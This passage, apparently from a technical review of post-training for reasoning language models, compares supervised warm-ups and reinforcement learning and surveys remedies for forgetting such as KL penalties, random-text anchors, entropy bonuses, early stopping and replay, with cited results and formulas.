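Chess experiments suggest the rule is not universal. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) found that supervised training on the best move alone, with no reasoning, led to effective reinforcement learning and the strongest play, but the model's reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. Training on sequences of several moves gave similar results, but the reasoning matched the chosen moves and reinforcement learning was more stable.

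### More pretraining in the subject

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, continued pretraining amplified the effect of the full reasoning but could not replace it. A model trained on a lot of mathematics may find several valid routes to an answer, so reinforcement learning can strengthen sound reasoning instead of lucky guesses.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. With longer pretraining, the model consistently improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after the same amount of it. This is evidence that pretraining on a subject helps a model learn that subject during reinforcement learning. Nobody seems to have tested whether extra mathematical pretraining would protect a model's mathematics during reinforcement learning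 on 50 coding problems, the case that matters most here.

### How much comes from the teacher

Part of the warmed-up model's lead over the plain model probably comes from its teacher, QwQ-32B, which is about ten times the student's size and already reasons well. But a large teacher isn't enough by itself. In the control with short solutions, the solutions came from Qwen2.5-32B, which is the same size as QwQ-32B, and they made the student much worse.

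Shrestha and colleagues also worried that QwQ-32B might suit their student unusually well because both are Qwen models, so they repeated the warm-up with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. This only partly addresses the worry, because that teacher is also a Qwen model, retrained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The gains in larger Llama and OLMo models are better evidence that the warm-up doesn't depend on the teacher and student sharing a family. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rose from 11.8% to 25.2% on MATH and from 23.0% to 33.9% on MMLU-Pro.

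How training uses a teacher's solutions also affects the result. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 128 problems with a teacher's worked solutions. Supervised training on the full solutions raised the model's average score by 3.0 points. Reinforcement learning that first showed the model part of each solution, then gradually withdrew it, raised the score by 9.0 to 10.5 points. Both methods used the same teacher solutions, but only the second made the model work out how to reach the answer itself.

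A teacher may not be essential, since Li, Pan and colleagues' model improved in mathematics after reinforcement learning on the same kind of puzzle without worked solutions. Shrestha and colleagues did not try this on their smaller model, so it is unclear how much of their warm-up's benefit comes from the puzzles and how much from QwQ-32B.

Some of the benefit may come from the form of the reasoning examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), supervised training on eight corrupted examples that kept only the form of reasoning, followed by GRPO, led to better results than GRPO alone, with a final accuracy of 69.3%. The model's accuracy after supervised training did not significantly predict its accuracy after reinforcement learning. A warm-up could therefore help by teaching a model to lay out its work and finish with a readable answer, even if it didn't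 teach the model to reason better. Not every form helps, however, since the 3-billion-parameter model dropped to 11% after training on short solutions.

### When imitation narrows a model

Supervised training can also erode a model's reasoning in other domains. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, it strengthens only the strategies in the worked solutions, not every strategy that would earn a reward. If those solutions never use an approach that another subject needs, the model can lose that approach before reinforcement learning begins.

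Their experiments suggest that the match between teacher and student matters. Training on solutions from Qwen3-32B caused much broader losses in Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base, and the Qwen student scored higher on GPQA-Diamond than the models trained by reinforcement learning. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also found that training on another model's reasoning can reduce capability, although its evidence comes mainly from GPQA-Diamond.

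These losses are not inevitable. According to *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), supervised training can generalise as well as reinforcement learning if it uses enough solutions from a suitable source. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which performance outside the trained subject fell, then recovered as training continued. A warm-up that stops too early could therefore leave a model worse prepared than a longer one.

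Training a model first on solutions that reason in different ways may reduce the narrowing. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on puzzle solutions, then by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model scored 65.1% on MATH-500 when the puzzle solutions came from twelve teachers and 34.1% when the same number of solutions came from one.

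That gap probably overstates the value of variety. Other teams measured higher scores for the same model before any training, so the warm-up from one teacher seems to have left it unusually weak or unable to finish its answers. But variety also helped in a stricter test, in which a smaller model trained on puzzles and other generated tasks and never on mathematics. The model scored higher on all four mathematics benchmarks with solutions from five teachers than with solutions from one.

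A single teacher can also supply varied solutions. Choosing the most varied solutions written by one model raised the chance of solving a mathematics problem within eight attempts by 3.4 to 6.2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found a likely reason by sampling eight answers to each of 64 problems before the reinforcement learning. GRPO needs both correct and incorrect answers to the same problem. The model trained on varied solutions produced both on 35 of the problems, compared with 30 for the model trained on similar solutions. Each additional problem with mixed results would matter more in a training set of 50 problems than in one of 17,000, but they did not test sets that small.

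Later training can overwrite what a model learns from a warm-up. In *Mind the Domain Gap*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) taught the same base model mathematics by supervised training or by GRPO, then trained both versions on code. By their measure, the supervised version retained 78.0% and the GRPO version 84.3%. The difference was much larger when the later training was on summaries than when it was on more mathematics. The warmed-up model showed a similar loss in coding, which improved during the warm-up and then fell back when the model trained on mathematics.

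### What the warm-up costs

The supervised stage is cheap. Shrestha and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 20 minutes for about $6 and a 14-billion-parameter model in 70 minutes for about $21, on the same six rented GPUs they used for reinforcement learning. These figures exclude the cost of generating the solutions with QwQ-32B.

The longer answers also slowed the reinforcement learning. The four runs together took 22.5 hours with the warm-up and 15.5 without it, and the extra seven hours cost about $126. Most of the extra time went on physics, where the warmed-up model's answers initially averaged 3,608 tokens.

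Most of the extra computation comes when people use the model. After the coding run, the warmed-up model wrote nearly four times as many tokens per mathematics problem as the plain model, and about 16 times as many per MMLU-Pro question. It scored 36.2% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 27.4% for the plain model.

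## Limiting drift and replaying earlier abilities during training

A warm-up changes the model before reinforcement learning starts, while other remedies change the reinforcement learning itself by keeping the model close to its original behaviour, stopping the run early, or bringing back problems the model could already solve. Even without these remedies, reinforcement learning usually does less damage to a model's other abilities than supervised training does.

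### Why learning from its own answers protects a model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the model in the coding run, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They made dozens of versions with different settings, some by supervised training and some by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and hardly changed scores on the unrelated benchmarks. Supervised training reached similar accuracy on the new task only with large drops in those scores, especially when the new task was mathematics.

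In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model for two passes on 10,000 to 13,000 problems from one task, then averaged the change in accuracy over the tasks they had not trained it on. The supervised models learned from answers generated by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The figures are in percentage points.

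| Model | Training task | Supervised: trained task | Supervised: other tasks | GRPO: trained task | GRPO: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
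| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Both teams credit on-policy sampling, in which the model learns from answers it has just written. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally, whereas supervised training pulls it towards someone else's text, however unlikely the model was to write it.

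Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 30% of attempts and by method B in 10%, and fails in the other 60%. If reinforcement learning removes the failures and changes nothing else, A and B keep their ratio of three to one, so the model uses A 75% of the time and B 25%. Supervised training on a solution that uses B would push B towards 100%. Both models would then solve the problem every time, but the KL divergence from the original model would be log(1/0.4), or about 0.92, after reinforcement learning and log(1/0.1), or about 2.30, after supervised training.

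Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the always-correct model closest to the original. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions. Cheng and colleagues' theory also gives a different end point when there is no KL penalty. The model then drops B altogether, which raises the divergence to log(1/0.3), or about 1.20, still well below the supervised figure.

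Experiments support the on-policy explanation. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues found that two methods using the model's own answers preserved old abilities better than two using answers from elsewhere, whether or not the first two penalised wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that a model forgets much less even in supervised training if it writes new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

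Averages can hide serious losses. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, trained vision-language models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on one domain at a time. Accuracy on a test of counting objects in images fell by up to 67% of its starting value, while the average over all tests outside the training domain stayed flat because other scores rose. They recommend reporting the average relative change over the $k$ worst-affected tests, starting with $k=1$. For Shrestha and colleagues' coding run, the value at $k=1$ is −32%, because mathematics fell the most.

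### Whether drift predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that the amount of forgetting depends on how far the model has drifted on the new task. They measure drift as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $x$ is a problem from the new task, $y$ is a possible answer, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one. The measure would be very useful if it worked, because a developer could estimate the damage to every other ability without testing any of them.

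They first tried it on a small image network trained to tell even digits from odd ones and to recognise clothing. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured its accuracy on clothing. Drift on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise drift caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is stronger evidence that drift causes forgetting than the correlation alone. In the language models, drift explained 71% of the variation.

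Chen and colleagues found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost only 0.9 points on other tasks after GRPO on Countdown, despite a divergence of 34.9. It lost 14.0 points after supervised training on its own correct answers to general knowledge questions, although the divergence was only 3.0. Divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so differences in answer length may explain part of this mismatch. The measure seems better suited to comparing training methods on one task than to predicting losses across tasks.

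### When a few problems repeat for hundreds of steps

Neither study tested heavy repetition. Shenfeld and colleagues made one pass through their data and Chen and colleagues made two, compared with about 20 in Shrestha and colleagues' physics run. On-policy sampling keeps each step close to the model's current behaviour, but many small steps in one direction can still add up to a large change. The theorem about the closest always-correct model covers only the answers to a single problem, so it doesn't establish what happens on others.

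The one-problem experiments suggest that a model can drift far on its training problem with far less damage on other problems than the drift would predict. The model that Wang and colleagues trained on the sail problem still did well on test problems after its reasoning on the sail problem had turned to gibberish. They did not measure its divergence from the original model on the sail problem, but it must have been large, since the original model would almost never write such text and the trained model had largely stopped writing ordinary prose.

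The opposite mistake would matter more in practice. A model trained on 50 coding problems might change only a little on those problems but much more on mathematics, and low drift on the training problems would then be falsely reassuring. Researchers could check by measuring divergence separately on the training problems, new coding problems and mathematics problems at several points in a run. No one seems to have done this with a very small dataset.

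### The KL penalty

The KL penalty is a term in the training objective that penalizes drift. Wang and colleagues tested it by adding the terms of their objective one at a time and training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the sail problem with each version. The scores are percentages, and each is the highest the run reached on that test.

| Terms in the objective | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.8 | 15.4 |
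| Reward, weight decay | 71.4 | 16.3 |
| Reward, weight decay, KL penalty | 70.8 | 15.0 |
| Reward, weight decay, KL penalty, entropy bonus | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| The same with three times the entropy bonus | 73.6 | 15.4 |
| Reward, entropy bonus | 75.6 | 17.1 |

Adding the KL penalty changed the MATH500 score by 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500. Such a small effect is unsurprising, by a rough calculation. Going from solving a problem half the time to solving it every time requires a KL divergence of at least log 2, about 0.69. With the weight of 0.001 used here, the penalty for that divergence is about 0.0007, while the reward rises by 0.5. The penalty is far too weak to stop the model from learning the problem, and it probably has little effect on how the model learns it.

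This test doesn't show whether the penalty protects other subjects, because both scores are in mathematics. Chen and colleagues measured other tasks too, using a penalty weight of 0.05, fifty times the weight in this test. Models trained with and without the penalty had similar gains and losses, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. This is the most direct evidence that an ordinary KL penalty isn't what protects other abilities, although it comes from training on thousands of problems.

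Stronger penalties can preserve more of a model's earlier abilities, but they also slow learning. In *Beyond Forgetting*, models learned related reasoning tasks in sequence, with a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before each new task. The penalty added 5.4 points to the final average by improving retention of earlier tasks, but took away 5.0 points by making the models worse at learning new ones.

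The KL penalty also requires more computation, because a reference model must run alongside the one being trained. Kumar and colleagues measured 37% more time per step for GRPO with a KL penalty than for their baseline without one.

No one seems to have tested how the penalty affects other domains when a model trains on 100 problems or fewer. Wang and colleagues found that training on one mathematics problem raised scores on school science questions, but their standard settings included the penalty, and they did not repeat that test without it.

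### Penalising drift on random text

An ordinary KL penalty measures drift only on completions to the training problems. Kumar and colleagues instead measure it on sequences of 2,048 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. These sequences, called anchors, are meaningless, but the original model still assigns probabilities to what comes next at each position, and the penalty holds the trained model to similar predictions:

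$$L_{\text{anchor}}=\frac{\lambda}{BT}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_{i,t}\,\lVert\mu_{i,t}-\mu^{*}_{i,t}\rVert^2$$

A batch contains $B$ anchors, each with $T$ positions. A language model represents every token as a vector, and $\mu_{i,t}$ is the average of these vectors, weighted by the current model's probabilities for the next token. The original model's average is $\mu^*_{i,t}$. Comparing vectors penalizes a switch to a near-synonym lightly and a switch to an unrelated word heavily. The weight $w_{i,t}$ is largest where the original model was choosing among a few plausible tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

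Across three training domains and three model sizes, the largest loss on any untrained test ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% of the starting score. Every other method tested, including GRPO with a KL penalty, lost at least 36% on at least one test. Given enough of them, random anchors did as well as real images and questions chosen to cover five kinds of ability. The software runs the original model on the anchors once and stores the results, so each training step takes only about 11% longer.

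This is the most promising result for developers who can't predict which ability will suffer, but it is limited evidence about the coding run. The four text-only models in the study forgot little even without anchors, so the large benefits come from vision-language models. The theory behind the method also implies that random anchors cannot prevent interference between the trained skill and closely related ones, and mathematics and code may be that closely related. No one seems to have tried random anchors with 100 training problems or fewer.

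### The entropy bonus

The entropy bonus adds $\alpha H$ to the objective, where $H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$ for the probabilities $p_v$ of the possible next tokens, averaged over positions. With $\alpha$ at 0.001, the bonus raised the MATH500 score from 70.8% to 74.8% in Wang and colleagues' tests. This gain is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, but adding the bonus when training on the reward alone gave a similar gain, from 71.8% to 75.6%, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The bonus needs almost no extra computation. Its main drawback is the risk of instability, and tripling $\alpha$ lowered both scores.

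The bonus could help or harm performance in other subjects. It might preserve strategies that other subjects need but the training problem doesn't, but it also lets the reward keep changing the model after saturation. Wang and colleagues' science results come from runs with the bonus, and no one seems to have compared them with runs without it.

### Stopping early

Early stopping limits how long the model trains without changing the objective, but it is hard to choose when to stop. Wang and colleagues trained 14 models on one problem each, and the models reached their best MATH500 scores anywhere from step 20 to step 1,940. Some runs peaked early, but in others, stopping once the model had mastered its training problem would have lost much of the later improvement.

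Developers who watch only scores in the trained subject can't tell when erosion begins in another, so they don't know when to stop training. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model only on mathematical reasoning. Its performance on a perception task fell below the original model's after about 100 steps and eventually dropped by 7%.

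The remedy is to test the model on another subject during training and stop when its score there drops. In the coding run, each update used about 100 completions, so having the model answer 200 mathematics problems every 20 updates would have required roughly 10% more completions. The standard error of the difference between two such tests is about 5 points, so they would probably have revealed a loss of 13.8 points before the end of the run, but not a loss of 3 points.

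Rahman and colleagues' runs on eight problems come closest to testing early stopping with a very small dataset. At saturation, scores in other subjects had improved. But later scores give little sign of erosion outside the trained subject, so the runs don't show that stopping at saturation would have prevented any harm. A stronger test would record the mathematics score throughout a run that does cause erosion, such as the coding run.

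### Replaying successes from the trained subject

Replay brings earlier material back into training. Most studies use it to keep a model from forgetting how to solve problems in the subject it is training on, rather than to protect its reasoning in other domains.

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, split a model's improvement into two parts. For each test problem, they record the best success rate the model has reached so far. Averaged over the problems, the attained gain is this best rate minus the starting rate, and the unrecovered loss is the best rate minus the current rate. The net improvement is the gain minus the loss. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, it gained 28.2 points but lost 17.5, so accuracy rose by only 10.7 points, from 23.7% to 34.4%.

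They trace part of this loss to changes in the mix of completions a model learns from as it improves. To isolate the effect, they collected successful completions from reinforcement learning runs and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and subject. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on code, the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled.

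Their remedy stores correct completions as training goes on and adds a second term to the objective:

$$J_{\text{total}}=J+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log\pi(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

Here $J$ is the usual objective, $o$ is a stored correct completion of length $L$ to problem $q$, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The second term is ordinary supervised training on the model's own past successes. The software more often chooses problems that the model has recently done poorly on, and it waits before choosing the same problem again. With replay, Qwen3-8B-Base had an unrecovered loss of only 4.5 points and reached 41.3%. Unrecovered loss fell in seven of the eight combinations tested. In most of the mathematics and coding runs, each step trained on 256 stored completions as well as 512 new ones, which takes extra computation but no extra sampling.

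In one of these experiments, which resembles the coding run, Shen and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 320 programming problems. Replay barely changed its average coding accuracy (66.7% without replay, 67.0% with it). The chance of solving a problem within 64 attempts was 80.0% without replay and 83.5% with it, compared with 85.8% for the untrained model. They did not test mathematics, and no one seems to have tried the method on 100 problems or fewer.

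Replaying stored solutions to coding problems might not prevent erosion in other domains, because these solutions help preserve the model's ways of writing code but don't directly preserve its algebra. With only 50 problems, the model would also train repeatedly on solutions to the same problems, which brings back some of the risk of rote learning that fresh sampling reduces.

Qin and colleagues store problems instead of answers. When a model gets all eight attempts at a problem right, their method adds the problem to a queue with 25% probability. Every fifth step, problems from the front of the queue fill a tenth of the batch, and the model answers them again. A problem leaves the queue if all the new answers are right and goes to the back if any are wrong. The model got at least one answer wrong in 21% of 1,275 such reviews.

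These reviews made up about 2% of the training problems and required no extra completions, because they replaced new problems. An 8-billion-parameter vision-language model trained this way averaged 64.1% on eight reasoning benchmarks, compared with 60.3% under plain GRPO. But the training set had 123,000 problems, so without reviews a problem might never have come up again. In the coding run, each problem already returned about every five updates without a queue, so this kind of review would probably change very little.

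### Replaying other abilities

To protect subjects outside the training set, replay has to include material from them. Phan and colleagues mix general tasks, such as locating objects in images, into reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Their method, RECAP, adjusts the weight of each of $K$ objectives as training proceeds:

$$\lambda_k=\frac{K e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j/T}},\qquad s_k=\frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k}+\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\tilde\mu_k}$$

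Here $\mu_k$ is an objective's average loss over the most recent steps, $\tilde\mu_k$ is its average over the same number of steps before that, and $\sigma_k$ measures how much the loss fluctuates. The constant $T$, normally 5, controls how much the weights differ. With RECAP, the model that had lost 7% on the perception task finished about 2% above its starting point.

The replayed data probably matter more than the weights. If one objective's loss has fallen from 1.25 to 1, another's has stayed at 1, and a third's has risen from 1 to 1.25, their weights are about 1.05, 0.99 and 0.96. The differences are small, and the ability that is getting worse receives the least weight, when protecting it would require the most. The formula mainly reduces the emphasis on objectives the model has already mastered.

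*Beyond Forgetting* offers the clearest comparison of what to replay. Models trained on five series of reasoning tasks, one task at a time, lost only 2.5 points on earlier tasks on average, but reached just 88% of the accuracy of models trained on all the tasks together. Replacing some of the new problems with earlier ones, and having the model generate new answers to them, raised this relative accuracy to 103%.

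Replay helped only when the model wrote new answers. On a series of ten algorithmic tasks, final accuracy was 49.9% without replay, 47.5% when the model trained on answers written by an earlier version of itself, and 63.3% when it wrote new ones. This seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' experiments, where stored answers helped, but the methods differ. Shen and colleagues added stored answers, with a small weight, to a full batch of fresh ones, whereas in the ten-task experiment stored answers replaced fresh ones.

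The gain from replaying problems came from learning new tasks better, while retention of earlier tasks was slightly worse than without replay, by 0.9 points. The tasks in each series were similar, so practice on one often helped with another. Code and mathematics may not help each other in the same way in a small model.

Neither form of replay seems to have been tested with 100 problems or fewer. A simple test would repeat the coding run with one mathematics problem in each batch of ten, which would require no additional completions. Because the model would then be training on mathematics, its mathematics score would no longer measure erosion. Measuring erosion would require a score in a subject that neither the coding nor the mathematics problems cover, such as history.
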